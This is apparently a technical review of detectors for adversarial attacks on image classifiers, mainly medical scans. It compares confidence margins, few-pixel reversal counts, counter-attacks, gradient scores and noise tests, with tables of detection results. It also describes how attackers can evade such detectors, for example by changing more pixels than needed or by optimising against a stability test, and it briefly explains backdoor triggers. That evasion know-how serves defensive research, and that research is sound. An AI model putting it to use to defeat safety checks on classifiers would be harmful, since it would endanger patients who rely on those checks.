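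One part of the link between margin and flipping needs no linearity at all. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, proved that any change which flips the class must satisfy

$$m \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2$$

where $\Delta$ lists how far each logit moved. The proof is short. Let the predicted class's logit move by $a$ and the new winner's by $b$, ignoring signs. To close the gap, $a + b$ must be at least $m$. And $a + b$ can never exceed $\sqrt{2}\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, which is at most $\sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2$.

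For a two-class network with two logits, flipping a classification from 0.99 confidence requires moving the logits an L2 distance of at least 3.25, while flipping one from 0.60 requires at least 0.29. These minimums apply whether the change alters five pixels or blurs the whole image. They can rule out a flip but can't guarantee one, so the search can still fail on an image with a tiny margin if no small set of pixels moves the logits much.

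The margin tracks the distance to the boundary more closely on some networks than on others. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) measured both for 10,000 test images on each of 32 networks trained to resist attacks, using the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photograph collections. They ranked the images by margin and by L-infinity distance, then compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.85. When the margin was used to identify images that an attack could flip within a distance of 8/255, the AUC was 0.98 on the network with the highest correlation and 0.67 on the network with the lowest.

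Diagnostic classifiers usually have no such training. Ngnawé and colleagues warn that in a fragile network every image lies close to the boundary, so the distance may mean little, and *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026) gives the same warning for classifiers of lung tissue. This may affect the reversal count less, since many clean images keep their classification when one or two pixels change, even on an ordinary network. None of these studies measured how well confidence predicts the reversal count.

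### Undoing a sparse attack

Suppose an attacker changes $k$ pixels of a clean image $x$ and obtains an adversarial image $x'$ with a different predicted class. Restoring those $k$ pixels brings back $x$ and its original class. The adversarial image can therefore be flipped with at most $k$ changes:

$$r(x') \le k$$

This looks like a guarantee of detection, and for a complete search it is. The difficulty is that the clean image also flips with $k$ changes, namely the attacker's own:

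$$r(x) \le k$$

A test with a budget of $k$ pixels flags both.

Testing a clean image means running a $k$-pixel attack on it, and the test raises a false alarm whenever the attack succeeds. The test's false alarm rate therefore equals the attack's success rate on clean images when both use the same search and settings. This holds even if the search is incomplete, as long as both rates are measured on the same images, including those the classifier gets wrong.

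Suppose changing five pixels can flip the classification of 3% of a hospital's clean scans. An attacker limited to five pixels can succeed only on those scans, and a test that searches every five-pixel change would catch every successful attack while falsely flagging 3% of clean scans. If five pixels can flip 60% of the scans, the test still catches every successful attack but falsely flags 60% of clean scans. The test is therefore most useful on classifiers that sparse attacks rarely fool.

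Measured accuracy also depends on which images a study tests. If the study tests successful five-pixel attacks and their clean originals in equal numbers, a complete five-pixel search flags every image. Its accuracy on that set is 50%, the same as guessing, even if such vulnerable images are rare in daily work.

The reversal count can work better than a fixed budget when the attacker has changed as few pixels as possible. Suppose $k$ is the smallest number of pixel changes that changes the clean image's class. Restoring any one of the attacker's changed pixels gives an image that differs from the original in only $k-1$ pixels. By the definition of $k$, that image must have the original class. The adversarial image therefore has a reversal count of 1 for any $k$, even if the model is not linear.

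In the example, it takes four pixel changes to flip the classification of the X-ray with 0.80 confidence. The attack lowers the margin by 1.5, which is 0.114 more than necessary, and leaves the wrong class with 0.53 confidence. Restoring any one of the four pixels raises the margin by at least 0.3, which is enough to flip the classification back. A rule that flags images with a reversal count of 1 would flag this attacked image but not its clean original.

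An attacker can remove this difference by changing more pixels than necessary. If the attacker changed ten pixels instead of four, the wrong class in the example would have 79% confidence. Undoing the attack would then take up to four pixels, as many as it takes to flip the clean image.

The test also has to find the right pixel, with no record of which ones the attacker changed. A search restricted to black and white can't restore a pixel whose original brightness was in between. If the margin is linear, this restriction does no harm, because moving the pixel past its original value in the same direction works at least as well as restoring it. On a real network, moving it past that value might work less well.

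### Dense attacks

The same argument gives no useful bound for dense attacks. If an attacker changes all 50,176 pixels of a greyscale image, it shows only that 50,176 changes are enough to reverse the result, but the test can change at most five pixels.

A dense attack can also move the margin much further than a few pixels can. Suppose that changing an average pixel over its full range moves the margin by 0.02. If the attacker changes every pixel by one grey level in the direction that reduces the margin, the margin falls by 50,176 × 0.02 / 255, or about 3.9. That is enough to bring an image with 98% confidence to the boundary, although a human would not see the change. The number of pixels the reversal test then needs depends on where the attack stopped and how much the most influential pixels move the margin.

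A weaker limit does exist for attacks with a small L2 size. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, use the network's Lipschitz constant $L$, the most that its outputs can change per unit of change in the image. For a clean image $x$ and a successful adversarial image $\hat{x} = x + \delta$, they show that

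$$m(\hat{x}) \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2 - m(x)$$

where $m(x)$ and $m(\hat{x})$ are the two images' margins. The attack first has to use up the clean image's margin, and only the remainder can build a lead for the wrong class. Since the detector has no access to the clean image, it takes $m(x)$ to be zero, the worst case, and flags every incoming image whose margin is below $\sqrt{2}L\epsilon$. No successful attack of size $\epsilon$ or less can escape this rule, but clean images with small margins can't escape it either.

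Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10, first with SortNet, a network whose design keeps $L$ at 1. The rule caught every attack within the limit, but its false alarm rate rose from 10.5% at an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 to 31.5% at 0.3 and 95% at 1.0.

An ordinary network has no useful known value of $L$, so for an ordinary VGG16, $L$ was estimated by attacking the incoming image. The detector caught every attack tested, but its false alarm rate rose from about 15% at an $\epsilon$ of 0.05 to about 93% at 0.5. Training the classifier to resist attacks lowered the rate at 0.5 to 32% for one version of the detector, because it gave clean images larger margins. The false alarm rate of such a detector thus depends on how many clean images have small margins.

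These limits are too small to cover most few-pixel changes. Switching one pixel from black to white has an L2 size of 1 in a greyscale image and 1.73 in a colour image. On both CIFAR-10 networks, a limit large enough to include such changes would flag nearly every clean image.

### The low-confidence flag

Attacks that stop as soon as the class changes, such as DeepFool, produce images that the classifier labels with low confidence. Flagging low confidence detects these images with no extra computation, because the classifier has already calculated the confidence.

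Ordinary scans also have low confidence when they are blurred, show early disease or resemble more than one class, and the classifier gets many of these wrong without any attack. An easy flip can therefore be a sign of an ordinary misclassification. *RAT* (2025) uses an image's distance to the decision boundary to find such errors, and reports that this distance works better than other confidence measures on many benchmarks.

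Ngnawé and colleagues distinguish a vulnerable image, which is a normal image with an adversarial one close to it, from an image that somebody has attacked. Their results show that a boundary-based score does not separate the two. The adversarial images they made to measure distances had margins well below the paper's detection thresholds, so the score would have flagged them along with the vulnerable clean images.

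Combining the flag with the reversal test gives four possible outcomes, each of which can have an innocent or a hostile explanation.

| | Flips within the pixel budget | Does not flip |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Innocent: a borderline or poor scan, or an ordinary mistake. Hostile: an attack that stopped just past the boundary. | Innocent: an ambiguous scan on which no few pixels have much influence. Hostile: a dense attack that stopped near the boundary on such a scan, or a flip that the search missed. |
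| High confidence | Innocent: a clear scan on which a few pixels have unusually large effects. Hostile: an attack that raised confidence but left the image sensitive. | Innocent: a clear scan with a stable classification. Hostile: an attack that went deep into the wrong class. |

A flip at low confidence is expected because the margin is small, so it adds only modestly to the suspicion that the low confidence already raised. A flip at high confidence is harder to explain by the margin and calls for a closer look at both the classifier and the image. The lower right cell will contain most clean scans, along with any attacked scans whose wrong classification is stable.

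Low-confidence images are a problem for detectors in radiology too. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) states that such images are easier to attack and more sensitive to random noise. It proposes discarding them, on the grounds that a doctor would rely only on confident predictions, and reports that its detector can then find up to 100% of attacked images.

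That figure leaves out the hardest cases to judge, and somebody still has to read the discarded scans. Discarding also offers limited protection against the fraudster described by Finlayson and colleagues, who starts with a borderline scan. The attack may make the model confidently misclassify that scan, and the rule would then keep the wrong prediction.

### What reversibility adds to confidence

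Once an operator knows the margin, the reversal test can add information only about local sensitivity, which is how far small changes to the image move the margin. The next table repeats the earlier calculation with every pixel effect halved or doubled, and its entries are reversal counts.

| Confidence | Effects halved | Original effects | Effects doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
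| 0.80 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 43 | 20 | 8 |

Of two images classified with 0.80 confidence, one can need 11 pixel changes to reverse the classification and the other only 2. An image with 0.60 confidence and low sensitivity also needs only 2, so a low count can reflect either high sensitivity or low confidence. An operator learns more by comparing each image's count with the counts of clean images of similar confidence than by applying one threshold to every image.

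Sensitivity helps detection only if it differs between attacked and clean images with the same margin. Kalita and Singh make this point about finding a classifier's mistakes. They applied six mild changes to each image (rotation, brightness, noise, contrast, blur and JPEG compression) and recorded how often the prediction stayed the same and how much its confidence changed. If correct and incorrect predictions with the same logits respond alike, these measurements can't improve on the logits.

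Among clean images with similar margins, Kalita and Singh found that the size of the logit movement separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUC of 0.515, barely better than chance. On low-resolution retinal scans, their main group of networks classified only 57–66% of images correctly, yet the predictions survived 91–94% of the pixel changes. Networks trained mostly on other classes missed most cases of drusen (deposits under the retina), and their wrong answers on these scans were as stable as any others. A classification that is hard to flip may therefore still be wrong, even if nobody has attacked the image.

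The results were different under attack. Kalita and Singh attacked 14 CIFAR-10 networks with PGD and measured how well two scores separated clean images from attacked ones. One score was confidence, with low values treated as suspicious. The other combined whether the prediction survived with how the confidence changed.

| PGD limit per pixel | AUC of low confidence | AUC of instability under mild changes |
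|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| 4/255 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 8/255 | 0.02 | 0.73 |

An AUC far below 0.5 means that the score usually ranks attacked and clean images in the wrong order. Attacked images had higher confidence than clean ones, but their predictions changed more under mild alterations to the whole image. If few-pixel changes have a similar effect, attacked images belong in the high-confidence, easily flipped cell.

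Flagging images with unusually high confidence would have given an AUC of 0.98 at 8/255, better than the instability score. But that rule would fail against an attack that stops at the decision boundary, and the operator doesn't know in advance which kind of attack to expect. The instability score, by contrast, shifts in the same direction under attack at all three perturbation limits.

An attacker can also aim for stability. When Kalita and Singh added a moderate penalty for instability to the attack at 4/255, the attack still changed 70% of predictions, and the detector's AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.67. A heavier penalty lowered the AUC to 0.09, but only 6% of attacks succeeded.

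Medical networks may be highly sensitive to pixel changes. *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks* (2020) tested how far attacks could move a network's internal features, and found larger movements for retinal photographs than for CIFAR-10. If pixel changes have larger effects, attacked and clean images both flip more easily, so a reversal test would catch more attacks but also wrongly flag more clean images.

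### Confidence and gradients on cell images

Babuc (2026), in *DAPHne*, combined confidence and sensitivity in a detector for histopathology, the study of tissue under the microscope. DAPHne measures sensitivity by the gradient instead of searching for pixels. Its suspicion score is

$$S(x) = \alpha\,g(x) + (1-\alpha)\,(1-c(x))$$

where $c(x)$ is the confidence and $g(x)$ is the normalized L2 size of the gradient of the classifier's loss, calculated for the predicted class. The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. One run of the network forwards and one backwards are enough to calculate the score, compared with thousands of queries for many pixel searches.

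Babuc set the threshold at the 98th percentile of scores for clean validation images, so about 2% of clean images should exceed it. Babuc then tested the detector against FGSM, PGD and an attack that produces the alterations with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of image generator. The table gives detection rates, with the AUC in brackets.

| Attack | Confidence alone | Confidence and gradient |
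|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 2/255 | 62.1% (0.73) | 84.6% (0.90) |
| PGD, 4/255 | 68.4% (0.77) | 89.8% (0.93) |
| PGD, 8/255 | 71.0% (0.79) | 92.3% (0.95) |
| GAN-based | 41.8% (0.62) | 81.6% (0.88) |

Using the gradient improved detection of every attack, especially the GAN-based one. In a separate comparison, confidence alone detected 55.9% of attacked images, the gradient alone 73.4%, and an equal mixture of the two 84.7%. Changing the mixture weight $\alpha$ to 0.3 or 0.7 changed the mixture's detection rate by less than two points, so the result does not depend much on the exact weight.

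In Babuc's test, a low-confidence flag caught 68% of the images attacked with PGD. This is surprising because Kalita and Singh's attack at 4/255 used the same number of steps and the same step size, and it made low confidence a much worse detector than guessing. Finlayson and colleagues likewise found average confidence of 100% after white-box PGD. The networks and images differed, which may account for some of the gap. Another possible reason is that Babuc counts lowering the classifier's confidence among the attacker's aims and doesn't report how many attacked images changed class. An attack that only weakens a correct prediction is easy for a confidence flag to catch and does less harm.

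The detection rates and AUCs for confidence alone are also hard to reconcile. A detector that caught 62.1% of attacked images at a 2% false alarm rate, and guessed at random about the rest, would have an AUC of about 0.80, but Babuc reports 0.73. Either many of the missed images had higher confidence than typical clean ones, as in Kalita and Singh's experiment, or some of the figures are wrong. The actual false alarm rate in those tests may also have been well above the 2% target.

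DAPHne's two signals are less separate than the formula suggests. The classifiers used cross-entropy loss, which for the predicted class is $-\ln c$. With two classes, the size of its gradient is

$$\|\nabla_x(-\ln c)\|_2 = (1-c)\,\|\nabla_x m\|_2$$

The gradient term multiplies the slope of the margin, which measures local sensitivity, by $1-c$. At 99.9% confidence this factor is 0.001, so the term nearly vanishes unless the slope is very large. The same factor limits the gradient when there are more classes. Both parts of the score therefore fall as confidence approaches 100%, and an attack that reaches such confidence is likely to go undetected. Using the slope of the margin directly would avoid this.

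The gradient's size also doesn't show how many pixels a reversal would take. Suppose the margin's gradient has an L2 size of 1 on a 224-by-224 greyscale image. If four pixels contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, each of the four has a slope of 0.5, and changing them all over their full range moves the margin by 2. If all 50,176 pixels contribute equally, changing four moves the margin by only 0.018. At equal confidence, DAPHne would treat these two images alike, but the first would be far easier to flip in a reversal test. Babuc's results support combining confidence with some measure of sensitivity, but they don't show how well a few-pixel search would work as that measure.

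The datasets were small. One had 4,049 images of single cells from cervical smears, in five classes, and the other had 76 bowel lesions in three classes. Babuc used 15% of each to set the threshold and another 15% for testing, which is about 600 cell images and 11 lesions for each purpose. About 12 of the cell images used to set the threshold lie above the 98th percentile, and 11 lesions are too few to support a 2% false alarm rate.

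Babuc did not test adaptive attackers and leaves them to future work. His white-box attacks used the classifier's gradients but did not account for the detector, so the detection rates apply only to attackers who don't try to evade DAPHne.

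## Evidence from detectors that attack the image again

No published detector seems to apply few-pixel reversal to medical images, though a little-known one may exist. *Attacking medical images with minimal noise* searches for minimal pixel changes that make a network misclassify chest X-rays and skin lesions, but uses them to attack the network rather than to detect attacks. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* tests a detector that disturbs medical images a second time, but with random noise instead of a search. The evidence on re-attack detectors, which attack an incoming image again and measure how hard it is to change its classification, comes from handwritten digits and everyday photographs.

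### The size of a second attack

In *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020) run the Carlini-Wagner attack on every incoming image and measure how large a change it takes to flip the class. If a small change is enough, they treat the image as suspicious. They credit the idea to Worzyk and Kramer, who tried it on handwritten digits in 2018.

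The Carlini-Wagner attack also penalizes large changes to the image. With $\kappa = 0$, only this penalty still applies once the image has crossed the decision boundary, so the attack shrinks the change until the image lies very close to the boundary. A second attack then has to move the image very little to cross back, whereas it has to move a clean image the full distance to the boundary.

Rottmann and colleagues prove a version of this argument for L2 distance. Let $x^*$ be the boundary point that the first attack converges to, and suppose the attacker stops at an image $\hat{x}$ less than $\epsilon$ away from it. The second attack starts at $\hat{x}$. Whenever it drifts more than $2\epsilon$ from $x^*$, its next step brings it closer again, so it stays within $3\epsilon$ of $x^*$ until the class flips. The flipped image $x''$ therefore satisfies

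$$\|x'' - \hat{x}\|_2 \le \|x'' - x^*\|_2 + \|x^* - \hat{x}\|_2 \le 3\epsilon + \epsilon = 4\epsilon$$

The longer the attacker runs the first attack, the smaller $\epsilon$ and the second change become. Clean images remain at some distance from the boundary, so in the limit the two groups separate completely and the AUC reaches 1. An attacker who works harder to keep the change small therefore produces an image that is easier to detect.

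The proof requires small steps, a large enough weight on flipping the class, and a network that is linear within each of many small regions. Rottmann and colleagues could only check these conditions on a toy problem with two input numbers, where the detector separated the groups perfectly. For photographs, they had to rely on experiments.

They ran those experiments with three versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which minimize L0, L2 and L-infinity distance respectively. The next table shows the results when the first and second attacks used the same version. The detection and false alarm rates are for CIFAR-10.

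| Distance | AUC, CIFAR-10 | AUC, ImageNet | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0.919 | 0.987 | 94.5% | 15.2% |
| L2 | 0.991 | 0.960 | 96.1% | 3.8% |
| L-infinity | 0.963 | 0.956 | 98.2% | 16.0% |

When the two attacks used different versions, the AUC was still between 0.89 and 0.997. The rates in the last two columns are probably a little optimistic, because the team chose each threshold to maximize accuracy on the same images. The paper's text also reports only 16 false alarms and 56 misses in 10,000 images, which doesn't match its table of counts.

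The L0 row reports the closest published result to a reversal test. The detector flagged a CIFAR-10 image if the second attack could flip its classification with at most five changes. It caught 4,723 of 5,000 attacked images and wrongly flagged 761 of 5,000 clean ones. At those rates, a hospital with ten adversarial images among 10,000 scans would get about nine correct alarms and 1,520 false ones.

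Two details make this result hard to convert into a pixel budget. First, the paper defines L0 over the individual numbers in an image, and a colour pixel has three, so five changes could mean as few as two pixels. Second, the result depends on the search method. GreedyFool flipped 56% of clean CIFAR-10 images with five pixels, compared with 15% for Rottmann and colleagues. The networks differed, but part of the gap may be because GreedyFool is better at finding small flips. If so, using it as the second attack would raise the false alarm rate considerably, while the detection rate has little room to improve.

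The images' final classes support the explanation. After the second L0 attack, 4,994 of the 5,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images were back in their original class, as expected if the second attack crosses the same boundary in reverse. With L2 attacks the share was 99.9%, but it fell to 73% when the first attack targeted a specific wrong class. Those images were still easy to detect, because the first attack had also left them close to a boundary.

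AttackDist, another detector of this kind, also uses the size of the second change. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, describe its two assumptions: the attacker's change is close to the smallest possible, and the smallest possible change ends near the decision boundary. An attacker can break the first assumption by changing the image more than necessary. Rottmann and colleagues left that case to future work. They kept $\kappa$ at zero throughout and expected that a larger value would still leave a detectable trace.

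### The effort of a second attack

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Attack as Defense*, count how many iterations a second attack needs. Their starting point was a comparison of how far clean and attacked images lie from the decision boundary, using CLEVER, a statistical estimate of the smallest change that flips an image. The attacks included BIM, which repeats small FGSM steps, and JSMA, a sparse attack that picks the most influential pixels in each round. These are the average scores for 100 CIFAR-10 images:

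| Image | CLEVER score | Clean score divided by this score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.385 | 1 |
| FGSM | 0.274 | 1.4 |
| BIM | 0.033 | 12 |
| JSMA | 0.013 | 30 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.0005 | 770 |

By this estimate, images changed by a sparse attack were 30 times closer to the boundary than clean ones. FGSM, which does not take the boundary into account, hardly changed the distance.

CLEVER takes up to 1,150 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, which is too slow for routine use. Counting the iterations of an ordinary attack is a faster substitute, provided the attack proceeds in small steps and stops once the class flips. FGSM can't serve as the second attack because it always takes one step.

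*Attack as Defense* offers a useful comparison for the reversal test because it applies both a sparse second attack (JSMA) and a dense one (BIM) to the same images. Each cell in the next table gives the AUC for the sparse second attack, then for the dense one. The two CIFAR-10 columns use different networks and attack settings.

| First attack | CIFAR-10, network A | CIFAR-10, network B | ImageNet |
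|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.654, 0.712 | 0.881, 0.899 | 0.973, 0.976 |
| JSMA | 0.946, 0.955 | 0.977, 0.989 | 0.996, 0.981 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.991, 0.998 | 0.884, 0.918 | 0.987, 0.973 |

The sparse and dense versions never differed by more than 0.06, while changing the network and the settings of the first attack made a difference of up to 0.23. The sparse version did slightly worse than the dense one on both CIFAR-10 networks and slightly better on most of the ImageNet attacks. Zhao, Chen and colleagues suggest that each step of a sparse attack is small relative to a large image, so the iteration count measures the distance more finely.

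Network A classified only 80.3% of its test images correctly. Zhao, Chen and colleagues argue that this low accuracy made its clean images easy to flip, which left little contrast with the images attacked by FGSM. A mediocre diagnostic classifier could have the same problem. The detector's accuracy would then depend partly on the classifier's, and a result from a network well trained on photographs might not hold for one a hospital trained on a few thousand scans.

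To set a threshold, they measure the iteration counts of 1,000 clean images and calculate how far a new image falls below the average:

$$z = \frac{\alpha - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\alpha$ is the new image's count, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the clean counts. If the counts follow a bell curve, flagging every image with $z$ below −1.28 gives a false alarm rate of 10%. When they don't, a mathematical transformation brings them closer to one. The ranking rule for the reversal test avoids this step, because it makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

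On ImageNet, the sparse second attack needed an average of 6 queries to flip an attacked image and 67 to flip a clean one. A threshold of 11 queries detected 95.4% of attacked images, with a false alarm rate of 11.4%. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 6 and 33, and a threshold of 13 detected 92.6% of attacked images but also flagged up to 26% of clean ones. The team chose this threshold to match another detector's false alarm rate, and a different threshold could have given a lower rate.

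JSMA can change more than one pixel in an iteration or return to a pixel it has already changed, so these query counts are not pixel counts. An image whose classification flips after six iterations may have a reversal count above or below six.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the detector. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of these attacks fell from 72% to 0%, but only when the team combined the detector with a network trained to resist attacks. On handwritten digits, it fell from 100% to 0% when they added a second detector that catches large changes. Because both results come from combined defenses, the detector's own attack on the image may account for only part of the drop. The tests still go further than those of Rottmann and colleagues, who did not include attackers who knew about the detector. Kalita and Singh argue that detectors should be tested against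 adaptive attacks as well as standard ones, because many detectors that work against fixed attacks fail when the attacker knows about them.

*Attack as Detection* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to other abnormal images, including backdoored ones. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants during training so that the network gives any image with a certain mark, the trigger, the class the attacker wants. Because the network responds very strongly to the trigger, backdoored images are often harder to flip than clean ones, and a detector that flags only easy flips would miss them. Flipping a backdoored image can take a great many iterations, so the method stops after a fixed number and examines the network's internal values instead.

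### Flagging images that are hard to flip

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, flag an image when a gradient search takes too many steps to change its classification. They start from theoretical work suggesting that nearly every natural image with as many dimensions as a large photograph lies close to a decision boundary. The search should therefore change a clean image's classification quickly. If it doesn't, an attacker may have moved the image deep into the wrong class.

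The detector pairs this rule with a random-noise test. An ordinary attack leaves the image just past the boundary, where noise easily changes the prediction. An attacker who wants the image to survive noise has to push it further past the boundary, which should make it detectable by its step count. The step count alone could not distinguish ordinary attacked images from clean ones, and it did so only once the attacker began to optimize against the noise test.

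Yu and colleagues tested the detector on 1,000 ImageNet photographs against attackers who knew both rules. The attackers could change each pixel value by up to 10% of its range, enough to visibly distort many of the images. At a false alarm rate of 20%, the rule that counts the steps to a randomly chosen class caught 21% to 88% of attacked images, depending on the attack and its settings. The two rules together caught 49% to 81%, but a later adaptive attack defeated the combined detector. Against attackers who knew only the classifier and could change each pixel value by at most 3% of its range, the combined detector caught about 98% of attacked images at a false alarm rate of 5%.

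Yu and colleagues also counted the steps needed to reach any other class, which is closer to the reversal test because that test accepts any flip. At a 20% false alarm rate, this version caught between 0.1% and 15% of attacked ImageNet images, while flagging images at random would have caught 20%. Attacked images were therefore less likely than clean ones to take many steps, the opposite of what the rule relies on.

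The average running times on ImageNet show the same contrast, in seconds per image:

| Search | Clean | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards a random class | 0.40 | 1.06 | 3.46 |
| Towards any other class | 4.51 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

Attacked images took longer than clean ones to reach a randomly chosen class, but far less time to reach any other class. One possible explanation is that an attacked image still lies close to its original class, which an untargeted search soon finds, while a class picked at random from 1,000 may be far away. Another is that the attackers knew the detector looked for images that were hard to flip, and designed theirs to flip after a single step.

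Counting steps is an imperfect way to measure an image's distance from the boundary. For clean images, reaching any other class took eleven times as long as reaching a chosen one, even though it can't require a larger change. The number of steps must therefore also depend on how well the search works. Yu and colleagues describe such a problem on CIFAR-10, where the network gave clean images probabilities so close to 100% that the search with no target took far too many steps. The version of the detector that uses this search caught no attacked images on that dataset. They advise against using their detector on CIFAR-10 for this reason and because smaller images lie further from the boundary and the CIFAR-10 network tolerated much less noise.

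If a classifier labels scans as healthy or diseased, an image can be pushed to only one other class. Targeting a random class is then the same as targeting any other class, and both give the same step count. None of these experiments shows whether that count would be higher or lower for an image that had already been attacked.

### Which attacks suit which rule

The right rule depends mainly on where the attack stops. Flagging images whose classification is easy to flip works if the attacked image ends up closer to a boundary than clean images usually are, and flagging those that are hard to flip works if it ends up further away.

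This comparison uses the X-ray with 0.80 confidence from the linear example and assumes that the attack changes the margin but not the pixel effects. DeepFool, or Carlini-Wagner with $\kappa = 0$, leaves the wrong class with confidence far below 0.80, so the attacked X-ray is easier to flip than the clean one. PGD with a generous limit, or Carlini-Wagner with a large $\kappa$, can leave the wrong class with confidence far above 0.80, which makes the attacked X-ray harder to flip. If the wrong class also ends up at 0.80, neither rule works, because the attacked and clean X-rays are equally easy to flip.

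An operator could flag both the images that flip most easily and those that are hardest to flip. For a total false alarm rate of 5%, the detector might flag 2.5% of clean images at each extreme. This would cover more kinds of attack but detect fewer attacks of each kind, since each threshold has to be stricter. An attacker who knew about both thresholds would aim for a result between them, which requires changing the image only modestly more.

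How far an adversarial image ends up from the decision boundary depends as much on the number of steps and the limit on each pixel's change as on which attack is used. BIM, like PGD, keeps taking steps and could push an image deep into the wrong class, but in *Attack as Defense* it left CIFAR-10 images 12 times closer to the boundary than clean ones. High confidence is also an unreliable sign of distance from the boundary, since Kalita and Singh's PGD images had confident but unstable predictions.

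This uncertainty extends to medical images such as those of Finlayson and colleagues, which white-box PGD caused a classifier to mislabel with 100% confidence. Nobody seems to have counted how many pixels a detector would have to change to reverse the misclassification.

Morimoto and colleagues encountered the same limit when they used a second attack to recover the original class of an image already known to be adversarial. Their method attacks the image until its class changes and takes the new class as the answer. They tried it on pictures and speech, with up to seven attacks. It had difficulty with black-box attacks that ended some distance from the boundary, and with attacks aimed at a class that the model had considered unlikely for the original image. Such a class tends to be far from the original, so the second attack may reach some other class first.

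### Detectors built for one-pixel attacks

Rottmann and colleagues point out that an attack that minimizes the number of changed pixels changes those few as much as possible, leaving spikes that are easy to detect. A detector can therefore look for a one-pixel attack by finding a pixel that doesn't fit its neighbours, without testing how changing that pixel affects the diagnosis.

Published one-pixel detectors seem to work mostly this way. One uses a machine-learning model to find modified pixels. OPA2D, Nguyen-Son and colleagues' framework for one-pixel attacks, includes a detector that classifies images as original or attacked. Both are meant to recognize attacked images, and neither is known to judge an image by how easily its classification can be reversed.

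Looking for odd pixels doesn't depend on the classifier's margin, so it doesn't flag a scan merely for being borderline. But a faulty element in the scanner's detector or a tiny speck of calcium can also produce odd pixels, and a dense attack, which changes many pixels slightly, leaves no single pixel that stands out.

A detector could also combine the two approaches by replacing each odd pixel with the average of its neighbours and checking whether the class flips. This would take a few queries instead of thousands and test the pixels an attacker is most likely to have changed. A flip would still not prove tampering, because the odd pixel might be a real speck of calcium on which the diagnosis depends.

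### From distances to pixel counts

The reasoning behind the counter attack also applies to pixel changes when the first attack stops at the decision boundary, because the wrong class then leads so slightly that changing one influential pixel can remove its lead. This holds whether the first attack was sparse or dense. The similar AUCs for sparse and dense second attacks in *Attack as Defense* and the mixed pairs of attacks tested by Rottmann and colleagues support this.

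The guarantee of perfect separation doesn't apply to reversal counts. It requires that the distances of attacked images can shrink towards zero while those of clean images stay larger. A reversal count can't fall below 1, and some clean images already have a count of 1. On the network where GreedyFool flipped 12% of clean images with one pixel, even an attack that gave every attacked image a count of 1 would produce an AUC of only 0.94, because the detector couldn't tell those clean images from the attacked ones. The number of queries might separate some of the tied images.

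This may partly explain why L0 gave the lowest AUC of the three distances on CIFAR-10. Rottmann and colleagues similarly suggest that an attack moves in coarser steps when it changes pixel values by the maximum amount. On ImageNet, L0 gave the highest AUC. GreedyFool needed far more pixels to flip a typical clean photograph there than on CIFAR-10, so a count of 1 stands out more on larger images. Medical scans are closer in size to the ImageNet photographs, which is mildly encouraging. However, if diagnostic networks are as sensitive as some of the medical studies suggest, clean scans may flip with fewer pixels than photographs of the same size.

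Thresholds don't transfer to a test that counts changed pixels. Rottmann and colleagues used an L2 threshold of about 0.008 on CIFAR-10, and no formula converts it into a number of pixels, because the effects of individual pixels differ between networks and between images.

A fixed pixel limit also discards information that the other detectors use. The second attacks of Rottmann and colleagues flipped the classification of every image, clean or attacked, so each image received a score. A search limited to five pixels will fail on many scans, and all of those receive the same result, "more than five". This does no harm if the detector only flags images that flip easily and its threshold lies within the limit. Zhao, Chen and colleagues similarly point out that a detector that counts iterations can stop at the threshold to save time, because an image that hasn't flipped by then counts as clean.

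Limiting the search to five pixels is a serious problem for a rule that flags scans whose classification is hard to reverse. The rule has to distinguish a scan that flips with eight changed pixels from one that takes forty, and a five-pixel search flips neither. Catching attacked images that lie deep inside the wrong class would require a much larger pixel budget, and most of the computation would go to clean scans.

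## Random noise in place of a pixel search, and the class it restores

A detector can also add random noise to an incoming image instead of searching for pixel changes that reverse its classification. If noise shifts the prediction more for attacked images than for clean ones, the detector can use the size of the shift to score how suspicious an image is. Researchers have tried this on medical scans.

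### A noise test on three kinds of scan

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, by Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, adds weak Gaussian noise to each scan, meaning a random value from a bell curve for every pixel, and runs the classifier again. The test repeats this eight times and takes the median. The suspicion score is the shift in the predicted probability of disease, and the detector flags the scan if the shift is larger than

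$$\theta = 2\,\mathrm{std}(t)$$

where $t$ stands for the shifts measured on clean scans. Suppose those shifts have a standard deviation of 0.04, so the threshold is 0.08. An X-ray whose probability of pneumonia moves from 0.97 to 0.95 passes. One that moves from 0.42 to 0.81 triggers an alarm, and the detector takes pneumonia to be the original reading.

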